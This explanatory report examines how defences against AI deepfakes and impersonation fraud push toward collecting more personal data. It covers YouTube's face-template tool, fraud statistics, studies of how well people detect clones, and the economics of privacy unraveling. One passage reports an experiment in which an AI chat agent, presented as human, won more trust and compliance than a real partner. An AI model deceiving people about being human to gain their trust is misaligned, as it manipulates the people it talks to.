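# When defenses against AI harms create pressure for more surveillance

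## How can protection against AI lead to more surveillance?

Generative AI has made it easy to copy a person's face or voice, commit fraud under someone else's name and fabricate evidence. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio clip that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Platforms, banks and governments protect people from such deception partly by asking them for proof, such as an identity document, a face scan or, in some proposals, a record of where they have been. This proof consists of personal data, so a measure that protects people can also give companies and governments more information about them.

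To use likeness detection, a tool that YouTube introduced in October 2025, creators must upload a government ID and a short video of their face. The tool searches newly uploaded videos for that face and lists those in which AI may have altered or generated it. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million YouTube subscribers as Doctor Mike, first saw a deepfake of himself on TikTok, where it was promoting a "miracle" supplement. He now uses YouTube's tool to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week, according to CNBC's *YouTube's new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025).

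YouTube uses that video to create a template, which *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a mathematical representation of the face rather than a stored photograph. According to YouTube's help pages, the company keeps the template, the video and the creator's full legal name for up to three years after the last sign-in, and deletes them if the creator turns the tool off. It also adds details from the ID to the creator's payments profile. YouTube says it asks for the ID to prevent abuse, which is a fair reason, because without the check an impostor could enroll as Varshavski and file complaints against his own videos. In return, YouTube notifies him of fakes and lets him request their removal, but it does not promise to grant the request and makes allowances for parody and satire.

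Experts told CNBC that Google's general privacy policy could allow it to train AI models on creators' faces. The heads of two companies that help clients protect their likeness said they would not recommend signing up for YouTube's tool, though both companies have a stake because they offer an alternative. YouTube replied that it uses the data only to verify identity and to run the tool. Its help pages now list one additional use, improving its detection models with the face and voice templates of creators who tick a box to allow it.

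The tool has expanded quickly. In March 2026 YouTube extended it to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists, who also had to submit an ID and a video selfie (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). YouTube opened it to all creators aged 18 and over in May, though not in every country, and since August a match can lead to a claim that blocks a video completely, according to Rijo. YouTube added voice biometrics in September (Macdonald, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, 2026). By November TikTok had a similar tool for politicians and government officials, who verify their identity through an outside service (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026).

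### The pattern in four steps

Varshavski's experience fits a sequence that also turns up in banking and in disputes over evidence:

1. AI makes some kind of deception cheap.
2. A sign of authenticity that people used to trust, such as a face, a voice or a video, loses value.
3. Somebody asks for a new proof, and supplying it takes personal data.
4. People who cannot or will not supply the proof lose access or credibility.

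On YouTube, the last step is mild because a creator who refuses to enroll can still file a privacy complaint, but they have to find each fake without the tool's help.

Banking is harsher, because a customer who fails the check may get no account. In June 2026, India's Ministry of Home Affairs warned that fraudsters were luring people into video calls, capturing images of their faces and using them to build deepfakes. According to *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (IANS, 2026), these could get through facial authentication and liveness checks, which test whether the person on screen is actually there. The ministry urged banks and payment firms to strengthen customer verification immediately, according to *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (The New Indian Express, 2026). But firms had already adopted face scans with liveness checks as a newer kind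 of proof for customers they never meet. Once AI can defeat these too, the sequence can start over, with a demand for further proof.

Protection against AI doesn't have to lead to more surveillance. The same advisory recommended that people lock their biometric profiles against misuse, which requires no new data from anyone. A company or government chooses to take the third step, and whether it had a workable alternative has to be judged case by case.

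### When real recordings lose their force

The word "deepfake" comes from pornography, where early users of the technique put celebrities' faces into sex videos. *Deep Fakes* (2019), a California Law Review article by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, uses the word more broadly for every kind of highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. It also names a related harm, the liar's dividend, which is the advantage a wrongdoer gains from being able to dismiss a real recording as fake.

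In a small example from September 2025, a video showed someone throwing black bags out of an upper window of the White House, and officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Hours later, President Trump said the footage was "probably AI-generated" (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags...*). The same day, a Venezuelan minister said that an American video of a strike on a boat was very likely made with AI (Associated Press, 2025, *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*). Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that once anything can be fake, "nothing has to be real".

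Chesney and Citron noticed that the liar's dividend grows with public education. The better people understand that video can be faked, the more plausible a guilty person sounds when claiming that a genuine video is fake. Warning the public about deepfakes is still worth doing, but it can also burden honest people. Someone who films a real assault may now have to show that the clip is genuine, and the obvious ways of doing so involve revealing who held the camera, where and when.

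### What a person may have to prove

"Verification" covers at least four different demands, and they call for very different amounts of data.

When a bank opens an account remotely, it confirms who the customer is with an identity check. The check links a person who isn't physically present to a legal identity, usually using an identity document and a live image of the face. YouTube asks Varshavski to complete the same kind of check.

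Other services need only one attribute, such as age. France has passed a law that bars children under 15 from opening new social media accounts from September 2026 and bans them from social media entirely from January 2027. *Escaping the sandbox*, a post on the technology policy blog net.wars, points out that enforcing the law will require everyone in France who uses social media to prove that they are old enough. The law is meant to protect children, not to stop deepfakes, but it shows how a rule about a minority of people can require proof from everybody. In principle, the service only needs to know whether a user is old enough, but if it asks for a passport, it also gets the user's name, date of birth and photograph.

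One operator with AI can run thousands of convincing accounts, so a forum or an online vote may need evidence that each account belongs to a different person, even when names and ages do not matter. Methods for showing this are called proof of personhood. They do not in principle require a name, but the easiest way to stop someone from registering twice is to record something about them that does not change.

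Last, a person may have to prove what they did or did not do. People can show an identity document or give a birth date whenever somebody asks, but evidence that a man was at home last Tuesday evening has to be recorded that evening, before he knows of any accusation. Anyone who wants to be sure of having such evidence must therefore collect it all the time, or rely on someone else who does. Of the four demands, this one leads most directly to continuous recording.

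Passing one of these tests proves little about the others. A verified customer can still commit fraud, and a verified human can still post lies. YouTube's tool may list genuine footage of Varshavski among the suspected fakes even with his face on file, and he has to sort the real videos from the fake ones himself.

### What counts as surveillance

Scholars use "surveillance" to cover more than the secret police and hidden cameras that many people associate with the word. A 2006 report for the UK's data protection regulator, quoted in the glossary of the British research center REPHRAIN, defined it as "purposeful, routine, systematic and focused attention paid to personal details", and listed control, entitlement and protection among its purposes. Under this definition, surveillance need not be secret or carried out by a state, and it can include attention that people agreed to.

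"Surveillance" has that wide sense in the rest of this report. It includes systematically collecting or examining data that people provide themselves, even if they do so gladly and benefit from it. A company that stores a passport scan, or matches the face against each new upload, is carrying out surveillance, but a clerk who glances at the passport and keeps no record is not doing so in any useful sense.

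By this standard, YouTube's search for Varshavski's face is surveillance, although it is voluntary and for his own protection. To find enrolled creators, the system also has to detect the other faces in a video, including children's. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and cannot identify anyone from them. If so, the system scans everyone who appears in a new video but keeps no record of people who haven't enrolled, so scanning them is a borderline case of surveillance.

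The drawback of such a wide definition is that almost any check counts as more surveillance. The important differences between checks are how much data they take, who holds it and for how long, what else the holders may do with it, and what happens to people who refuse.

### The idea from 2018 to 2025

Chesney and Citron raised this worry soon after the word "deepfake" appeared. The first draft of their paper *Deep Fakes*, dated July 14, 2018, set out to survey responses to the technology and the pitfalls of those responses. The published article claims to break new ground with its early warning about the incentives that deepfakes create for "privacy-destructive solutions". Chesney and Citron considered what would happen if fakes became cheap to make while detection and law both failed to keep up. They reasoned that people who could prove where they were and what they said would then be safer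 than people who could not, so companies would sell ways to prove it. They predicted a market for life logs, which continuously record a person's location, surroundings, words and acts, and feared that people who declined to keep one would seem to have something to hide. They did not claim that this worst case was certain to happen.

Seven years later, the Princeton professor Zeynep Tufekci brought a version of the argument to a general audience in a New York Times column published on August 11, 2025, *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional*. She was responding to a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez denouncing a jeans advertisement on the House floor. The television host Chris Cuomo had shared it as real, and Ocasio-Cortez told him to use his critical thinking skills. Tufekci (2025) argued that such skills are already inadequate and will soon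 be useless, since the fakes keep improving and a forger can generate many and publish only the best.

As she points out, Cuomo could have looked up the speech without reducing anyone's privacy, because Congress publishes what its members say. She is concerned about people who have no such public record and no staff to rebut a lie. She imagines someone caught on camera scratching a neighbor's car, who could call the video a deepfake or produce another video showing a different culprit. If the original video really is a deepfake, she asks, "How do you disprove it?"

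Chesney and Citron expected the pressure to come mostly from the market, through frightened individuals and cautious employers, while Tufekci fears it will come from the state. She pictures a government that installs more surveillance devices and writes the rules on handling evidence so that courts accept only its own recordings. She doesn't treat this as inevitable, and names several technical alternatives, including zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She claims that governments will fill the gap if nobody develops such tools in time.

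Three days later Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford and former litigator, replied in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* (2025) that the courts, at least, were coping. She reported that attempts to pass off deepfakes as real evidence seemed to be rare and easily exposed. Defendants from Washington to California had tried and failed to dismiss incriminating videos as fake. In May 2025 the committee that advises the federal courts on evidence decided that no new rule was needed yet, though it kept a draft ready. She also pointed out that the clip that fooled Cuomo was prominently labeled as AI-made, which makes it a poor example of a fake too good to detect.

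This is good evidence that American courtrooms were not in chaos as of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about the situations Tufekci described, because a school or an employer with a damaging clip usually has to decide without the opposing lawyers, rules of evidence and penalties for lying that a court has. The record is also more than a year old, and the fakes have kept improving.

### The ratchet as a hypothesis

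Many of these warnings also rest on the idea of a ratchet, in which surveillance grows with each new threat and does not return to its earlier level afterwards. Growth alone therefore does not establish a ratchet. YouTube's tool expanded from selected creators to all adult creators, and from faces to voices, in about a year. But the deepfakes that prompted it have not gone away, so there is no reason to expect it to have shrunk by now. Its terms also let creators leave and have their stored data deleted.

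The campaign group Privacy International, in *Defining the surveillance state*, draws on research for the UK regulator to describe how surveillance nearly always begins with a goal the public can agree on and then becomes routine. This is consistent with surveillance being hard to reverse, but governments can still end it. For example, net.wars mentions that Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has canceled digital IDs. Dropping a scheme early is presumably easier than dismantling one that banks and public offices depend on. To test whether surveillance outlasts its original purpose, researchers would need to find cases where the threat faded or a less intrusive defense became available, then count how many of the databases and legal powers survived.

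## How much AI impersonation and fraud is there?

Collecting more data to stop AI fraud is easier to justify when the threat looks bigger. The best official figure comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from the public. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was about 2% of the just over one million complaints it received and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

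### What the official figures count

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related whenever the information in it refers to AI. The count therefore includes complaints from victims who wrongly suspected a cloned voice and excludes those from victims who didn't notice a real one.

Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Typically, a stranger befriends the victim online and steers them to a fake trading platform, and AI lets the scammer hold thousands of these conversations at once. All investment scams together, with or without AI, cost victims $8.6 billion. The FBI interprets the gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how much AI was involved. That may be true, but there would also be a gap if most of the scams hadn't used AI.

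Impersonation of a particular person seems to be a much smaller part. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending money. The AI-related cases cost $30 million, out of $3 billion for all such fraud. "Distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. The FBI has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so its data can't show whether any of this is growing.

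The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, counts impersonation scams whether or not they involve AI. It received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, and says reported losses have nearly tripled since 2020. Impersonation is clearly growing, but AI is not necessarily the reason. Reports of government imposters rose by 40%, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls, and these don't require voice cloning. The agency's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government bodies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, so adding its totals to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

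Cases of two kinds of impersonation fraud fell in Britain between 2021 and 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Cases in which a fraudster posed as the police or the victim's bank fell from 29,406 to 6,016, and cases of CEO fraud, in which somebody poses as a senior person in the victim's organization, fell from 461 to 197. UK Finance is the banks' trade body rather than a regulator, but its report covers confirmed losses at member firms and goes back to 2020.

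A cloned voice should help most in these scams, yet they declined during the years when cloning became cheap. UK Finance credits publicity campaigns and the warnings that customers see before they pay. This kind of fraud can therefore shrink while the technology for it improves. Cloning may still have done harm, since cases might have fallen further without it, and the figures leave out failed attempts.

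All these databases miss most victims. *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup, 2026), a survey of more than 5,100 US adults, found that only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The $68 billion estimate is less reliable than the 13%, because it scales up the average loss of what must have been roughly 300 respondents. The median victim lost $500, while the total implies an average of about $4,500, so a few large losses must account for much of the total. If AI scams went unreported at the same rate, and the unreported ones cost as much on average as the reported ones, the FBI's $893 million would imply almost $7 billion in actual losses. That is probably too high, because people have more reason to report a large loss than a small one.

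### Can people tell a fake from the real thing?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington and colleagues ran two listening tests. In one, each participant heard 44 pairs of recordings, in which the two voices said different things, and judged whether both came from the same person. They weren't told that some of the voices were clones. In the other test, they heard one voice at a time and judged how natural it was. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

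Knowing a speaker's voice may not help people much in detecting a deepfake of it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that people detect voice deepfakes with 60% to 80% accuracy in many studies. But it also mentions a study in which participants heard a clone of a professor whose voice they knew, and they judged the clone correctly in only 37% of cases.

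In a smaller experiment, reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each listened to 16 clips of scam calls, some recorded by humans and some generated by AI, and judged 37.5% of them correctly. Random guessing should score around 50%, so the listeners were probably relying on misleading cues, such as how emotional the speaker sounded. With so few people and clips, the exact score means little. The nine participants who had taken part in security awareness programs did hardly better, misjudging 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

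Even at the better detection rates, listening would be a poor defense. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* also describes a large online experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which listeners spotted about 73% of deepfakes. If someone recognized real voices with the same accuracy and got 1,000 calls, 10 of them fake, they would catch about seven of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 267 real callers. In a public warning about impersonation, the FBI nonetheless advised people to listen closely to tone and word choice, while conceding that a clone and a real person "can sound nearly identical".

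The evidence on faces is older than the evidence on voices. Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, told a US Senate committee that people in one study did no better than guessing when they sorted real faces from generated ones, and that training helped only slightly. Other researchers had found that generated faces can seem more human than real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it.

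In text conversations, a scammer has days or weeks to win someone's trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 people chatted for seven days with two partners. They were told both were human, but one was an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partner. In a group of 22, that is roughly ten people against four, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment measured trust, which a romance scammer needs, but not whether participants could detect the AI.

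### The Arup video call

In January 2024, deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into sending about $25 million, according to a Deloitte article on banking fraud. She was the only real person on the video call in which the fake CFO told her to make the payment. The loss was about five times what Americans reported losing to voice-clone distress scams in all of 2025.

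Ntow (2025), in *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance*, wrote that the case showed how cloned voices and synthetic video can defeat "even robust safeguards". But if an employee can send $25 million because people she recognizes on a video call told her to, the safeguard is her ability to recognize them. Until recently, trusting that ability was sensible, and seeing several colleagues on the call would have made the request more convincing. Her recognition failed as a safeguard because the fraudsters controlled every face and voice she could compare.

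A check outside the call would probably have exposed the fraud. She could have phoned the CFO on a number the company already had, or the company could have required approval from a second person who had not been on the call. The FTC similarly advises people who get toll messages to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real. In another case that Farid described, a mother got a call in early 2023 from what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, and the scammer demanded $50,000. The mother called her husband and learned that the girl was safe at home. Phoning someone back or having a second person approve a payment doesn't require a new face scan or identity database.

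Arup wasn't the first company to lose money this way. In his testimony, Farid cites a British firm that lost $243,000 to a synthetic voice in 2019, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that lost $35 million in 2020 after a call from a supposed company director. Cases like these show that the technique works and that one success can cause a large loss, but they don't show how common it is, because reporters and expert witnesses pick the most dramatic examples.

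### How a forecast turned into a statistic

Some people cite far larger numbers than any the FBI has published for AI. In the same post, Ntow, a master's student at the London School of Economics, wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud had cost an estimated $12.3 billion in the United States in 2023 and would reach $40 billion by 2027. She cited Deloitte, a consulting firm that advises banks. But Deloitte predicted only that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion" by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023.

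The starting figure of $12.3 billion is almost the same as the $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime that people reported to the FBI in 2023. Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, described the baseline as American fraud losses in general and did not mention AI, according to Equipment Finance News. The figure therefore doesn't measure deepfake fraud in 2023. Ntow's mistake is understandable, since a Korean version of Deloitte's own article presents the whole amount as losses from generative AI fraud.

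To get from there to $40 billion, Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 types of crime for its exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates for them under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The conservative scenario came to about $22 billion, as Biometric Update reported. These figures are informed guesses by people who work on fraud, and the article describes them as a prediction, but people usually cite the $40 billion without the assumptions.

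Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion in losses may come true even if AI is responsible for only a small part of the increase. At Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year, losses would rise from $12.3 billion to $21.4 billion by 2025, which is close to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion for all internet crime that year. Complaints that mentioned AI made up only 4% of the FBI's total.

Percentages are even easier to misread. Deloitte also repeats a claim that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023, but doesn't give the number of incidents. A 700% rise is an eightfold increase, so a company that caught five deepfakes in a million identity checks one year and 40 in a million the next could truthfully advertise one. A better detector could produce the same rise without any change in what criminals were doing.

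### Fraud that needed AI and fraud that used it

Some frauds depend on AI more than others. The Arup call would have been close to impossible without it, because actors could hardly have passed for several colleagues on live video. Many investment and romance scams could have run without AI but would have needed more staff. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes how these operations already run on trafficked or coerced workers, who manage dozens of conversations at a time from scam compounds. A language model makes this old form of deception cheaper and perhaps more persuasive, which can mean many more victims. AI's contribution to distress calls is harder to judge, because callers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice.

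By this test, most of the $893 million the FBI reported probably comes from fraud that used AI but didn't need it, because investment scams make up 71% of the total. Some of these scams do depend on deepfakes, such as fake celebrity endorsements, but the FBI doesn't separate them from scams in which AI only wrote the messages.

The type of fraud affects which defenses make sense. An identity check at a bank can stop someone from opening an account in another person's name, but it can't stop a real customer from willingly sending money to a criminal. In Britain, about three-quarters of the losses from payments that customers were tricked into making now come from scams in which the victim meant to pay the recipient, usually for goods, investments or a relationship that turned out to be false. Checking the recipient could help prevent these scams, and UK Finance wants a law requiring online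 marketplaces to verify their sellers. The case for such a law would be about as strong if deepfakes did not exist, because the law addresses ordinary dishonesty.

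## Why would revealing more make a person safer?

A law can make online sellers identify themselves, but people also disclose information that nobody has the power to demand. They do this because observers judge a silent person by the others who stay silent. As people with good news disclose it, those who remain silent look worse as a group, so they have to disclose too. Economists call this process unraveling.

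### The crate of oranges

The textbook example is a merchant selling a closed crate of oranges. Opening the crate early would make the fruit rot, so the buyer can't count the oranges before paying. The buyer knows the crate holds at most 100 oranges and will count them on delivery. No law requires the merchant to say how many there are, but a merchant who lies about the number faces a stiff penalty.

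A merchant with 100 oranges will say so, because a buyer who hears nothing will assume there are fewer and pay less. The buyer knows this and concludes that a silent merchant has at most 99. The merchant with 99 now has the most oranges of the silent merchants and loses money by staying silent, so that merchant speaks up too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only a merchant with a single orange has nothing to gain by speaking.

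In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) traces the oranges example to a 1980 article by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. He credits the general result to Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who reached it independently in papers published in 1981. If their reasoning holds, banning lies is enough to bring out all the information, even if no one is required to disclose it. Merchants with few oranges would prefer that everyone kept quiet, but they can't stop the others from saying how many they have.

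### From fruit to personal data

Peppet, a law professor at the University of Colorado, begins with a driver named Tom Goodwin, whose insurance company had put a monitor in his car. Goodwin could get up to 25% off his premium by limiting his driving, mostly staying off the road after midnight and not slamming on the brakes. "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior," he told CNN. Goodwin is in the same position as the merchant with 100 oranges. Peppet asks what happens to drivers who don't want a monitor once enough good drivers have one. An insurer could start to treat refusal as an admission of bad driving.

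Such proof used to be expensive, and companies found it cheaper to search databases for clues about people. Sensors and digitally signed records have brought the cost down. Peppet imagines a "personal prospectus", a file of verified records from a person's bank, doctor and employers that the person can share with a click. For example, someone whose credit report contains another person's debts could use it to show a lender the correct history. But once lenders know that every applicant can share such a file so easily, they will wonder why one of them doesn't.

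Consent offers little protection against this. Privacy law, and most proposals for improving it, try to give people control over their information. Peppet argues that this control can harm them, because an employer or insurer can ask them to disclose the information. Clearer privacy notices don't solve the problem, since applicants who fully understand a notice will still disclose if refusing would leave them worse off. Frank Pasquale (2012), reviewing the article for Jotwell, wrote that the result would differ little from letting employers and officials demand the damaging information directly.

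Global Rainmakers, a company installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León, was counting on this. It planned to start with convicted criminals, who would have no choice, and expected other residents to volunteer because the scanners would be convenient at banks and on public transport. Jeff Carter, its chief development officer, said, "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help," and added that opting out would draw more attention to a person than joining. Carter was promoting his company's product, so his remark is better evidence of its strategy than of how León's residents behaved.

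There is a respectable argument that unraveling does no wrong. A driver who hides that he is dangerous gets cheaper insurance at the expense of careful drivers, and it is hard to see why anyone should have a right to that. Peppet takes this objection seriously and admits that the harm of pressured disclosure is difficult to pin down, but one of his students had felt it. A classmate was telling employers in interviews that she did not want children in the next five years, which pressured every other woman applying to say something similar, true or not.

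The objection is weaker when someone is falsely accused. A bad driver who refuses a monitor is hiding something that affects what his insurance should cost. If a deepfake shows a man committing a crime last Tuesday and he has no record of where he was, he lacks proof of his innocence but isn't hiding anything about the crime.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people appear in incriminating videos. Of these, 100 are guilty and 900 are innocent people framed with deepfakes. An employer who knows only these totals should put the chance that any one person in the videos is guilty at 10%.

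Suppose that 80% of the framed people produce a record that clears them. That takes 720 people out of the group and leaves 180 framed and 100 guilty, so 36% of those without a record are guilty. The 180 have done nothing new, and nobody has found further evidence against them, but the suspicion they face has more than tripled. If 95% of the framed can clear themselves, the figure rises to 69%.

| Framed people who clear themselves | Framed people left | Guilty people left | Guilty share of those without a record |
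|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

This creates the pressure to reveal more. Someone may accept a 10% suspicion to keep their movements private, but not a 36% one, and when that person reveals their movements, suspicion rises for everyone who still hasn't. An employer who dismisses anybody more likely guilty than not would at first dismiss no one. Once 95% of innocent people had provided records, the same employer would dismiss all 145 people without one, 45 of them innocent. The policy could still look like a success because it would have caught every guilty person and cleared 855 innocent ones.

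The example's main assumption is that guilty people cannot produce a record that clears them. If they could forge one as easily as framed people could supply a real one, 80% of both groups would be cleared, and the remaining 180 framed and 20 guilty people would face the same 10% suspicion as before. If only half of the guilty could forge a record, the figure would be 22%, compared with 36% if none could. Records that are harder to forge therefore give more protection to the people who keep them, but they also make everyone without one look more suspicious.

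The example also assumes that the employer knows roughly how many framed people can clear themselves, that a genuine record settles the matter completely, and that no other evidence separates the framed from the guilty, though these simplifications matter less. The starting mix of guilty and framed people also makes a large difference. If only 10 of the 1,000 were guilty, and 80% of the framed cleared themselves, a person without a record would still have only about a 5% chance of being guilty.

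### What stops unraveling

People often keep quiet when the drawbacks of proving something outweigh the benefits. Peppet cites a study of eBay car auctions in which sellers readily posted photographs of a car's exterior, which are cheap to take and easy to check later, but disclosed less when disclosure cost more. With personal data, one drawback is the loss of privacy itself, and people differ widely in how much they mind it. Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, reports an experiment in which participants could sell their personal data to a large German company for marketing. Roughly five in six sold their contact details, for as little as €5. About one in six persistently refused, some turning down as much as €50.

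If one in six of the framed people in the worked example never produced a record, 150 of them would remain alongside the 100 guilty, and suspicion of those without records would stop rising at 40%. People who refused would then protect one another to some extent. But someone who won't sell an address for €50 may be willing to reveal a location history when their job is at stake.

People have less reason to offer proof when observers will doubt it, because doubted proof has little value. Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, gives this as one possible explanation for why companies seldom advertise how carefully they handle customers' data, since customers can't easily tell whether a company keeps its promises. His article is about customers interpreting companies' silence, so it doesn't show that customers can safely stay silent toward companies. Peppet expects the two cases to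 differ because an insurer is much better than the average shopper at working out what a refusal means.

Silence is also less damaging when there are innocent reasons for it. In the orange example, a merchant who doesn't know how many oranges are in the crate can't prove his ignorance, so the buyer can't tell him from a merchant with a poor crate. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and two colleagues showed in 1990 that this can prevent complete unraveling. Most people accused of something are in a similar position because they never recorded where they were. That excuse is believable as long as hardly anyone keeps such records, but it would get weaker if life logs became common.

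People could protect that excuse by not collecting information about themselves, but they may not want to. *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal data?* (Schudy and Utikal, 2017) describes a laboratory game about acquiring health information, such as the result of a medical test. Theory predicted that everyone would acquire the information if it stayed private and nobody would if the other player automatically saw it. Participants did acquire it more often when it stayed private. When there was only a chance that it would leak, they behaved almost as they did under perfect privacy, creating information that someone might later expect them to reveal.

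Shared norms can give people another innocent reason to withhold information. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional. The top scorers submitted theirs, but African American and female applicants were more likely to hold back respectable scores. The study's proposed explanation was that many in these groups regarded the test as biased and didn't want to support it. An admissions officer who knows this can't assume every missing score is bad.

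Sometimes observers draw no conclusion from missing information. Most hospitals did not publish evaluations of their quality, and one explanation is that patients assume their own doctors are above average. In the market for salad dressing, low-fat brands printed nutrition labels before a US law required them, while fattier brands often did not. Shoppers could guess that an unlabeled dressing had more fat than the labeled ones, but not how much more, so they could not tell the worst products from the mediocre ones.

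Banning questions about personal information helps less than one might expect, because people can still volunteer information that favors them. As Peppet's student found out, a woman who doesn't plan to have children can tell an employer so even if the employer isn't allowed to ask.

### Laboratory tests

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015), in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, tested the theory with an invented labor market. According to the version of the study in Benndorf's thesis, 204 people in Berlin played 15 rounds in groups of six in 2011. In each round, the computer assigned every player a different productivity, and players simultaneously decided whether to reveal theirs. Those who revealed it earned their productivity minus a fee of 100 points, while those who concealed it earned the average productivity of all the players in their group who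 concealed theirs.

In one version of the market, the six productivities were 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If everybody conceals, each player earns the average, 483 points. The top player can earn 507 by revealing, after paying the 100-point fee. That lowers the average of the remaining five to 458, so the player with 582 also gains by revealing and earns 482. The same thing happens with the next three players, until only the one with 200 conceals. Everyone but the top player ends up with less than the 483 points they would have earned if all six had concealed, partly because the group has spent 500 points on fees.

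In another version, the productivities were 200, 210, 230, 260, 300 and 600. Only the top player should reveal. Once that player has left, the concealers earn an average of 240, while the player with 300 would get only 200 after paying the fee. The fee is too high for the process to continue past the first step.

The experiment also included a version in which theory predicts that three players will reveal their productivity. Some participants saw neutral wording, in which productivity was just a number. Others read that the number was their health status and that they could buy a health certificate to reveal it.

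| Players who should reveal | Predicted share revealing | Neutral wording | Health wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| Three of six | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Five of six | 83% | 62% | 53% |

Unraveling occurred, and it went further in the markets where theory predicted it would, but it tended to stop before the end. In the market where five players should have revealed, the player with 607 revealed at least 85% of the time under either wording, while the player with 448 revealed only about a third of the time. To see that revealing was better, the player with 448 had to work out that each of the four players above would reveal in turn. Benndorf and colleagues think that many people don't reason that far ahead, which lets some low-productivity players stay hidden among better ones.

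The word "health" made people more reluctant to reveal, even though the game involved no real medical information. When players would have done better by revealing, they still concealed 34% of the time with the health wording and 21% of the time with the neutral one.

Unraveling may go further outside the laboratory, where people who can watch others disclose don't have to predict it and can react when staying silent starts to hurt them. In a follow-up experiment, also in Benndorf's thesis, revealing cost almost nothing and participants played the employers as well. The lower fee greatly increased unraveling, as theory predicted, although low-productivity workers still concealed more often than they should have.

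These games are a better model of insurance or hiring than of false accusations, because the players who stayed silent had lower productivities to hide, while the silent people who matter most in the worked example are innocent. Neither experiment tested how harshly real employers or neighbors would judge someone who lacks an alibi.

### Drivers who let their insurer watch

The best field evidence comes from the kind of program Goodwin joined. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) used data on more than a million customers of a large US car insurer, covering 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded how much they drove, how fast, how often at night and how hard they braked. Drivers who agreed got an average discount of about 5%, and their driving then determined whether they got a further discount or a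 surcharge. On average, the monitored drivers saved an extra 7% at their first renewal.

Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the program, depending on the state and year. As theory would predict, they were safer than the rest, filing 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers in the six months after monitoring. Goodwin also seems to have been right about his best behavior, because drivers were about 30% safer while the device was recording than afterwards.

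But the unmonitored drivers did not face the pressure that Peppet feared. The insurer charged them the same base price as drivers who agreed to monitoring, and it hadn't raised that price when it introduced the program. A safe driver who refused monitoring missed a discount but paid no penalty.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver needed to expect a gain of $93 before accepting the device. This figure includes the effort of driving more carefully and the bother of deciding, as well as the loss of privacy. Because many safe drivers also disliked monitoring, refusal was weak evidence of bad driving. Competition also restrained the insurer, since customers facing a surcharge could switch to a rival. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the most profitable policy was a surcharge of just 2.7% on unmonitored drivers and a 22% discount for those who signed up.

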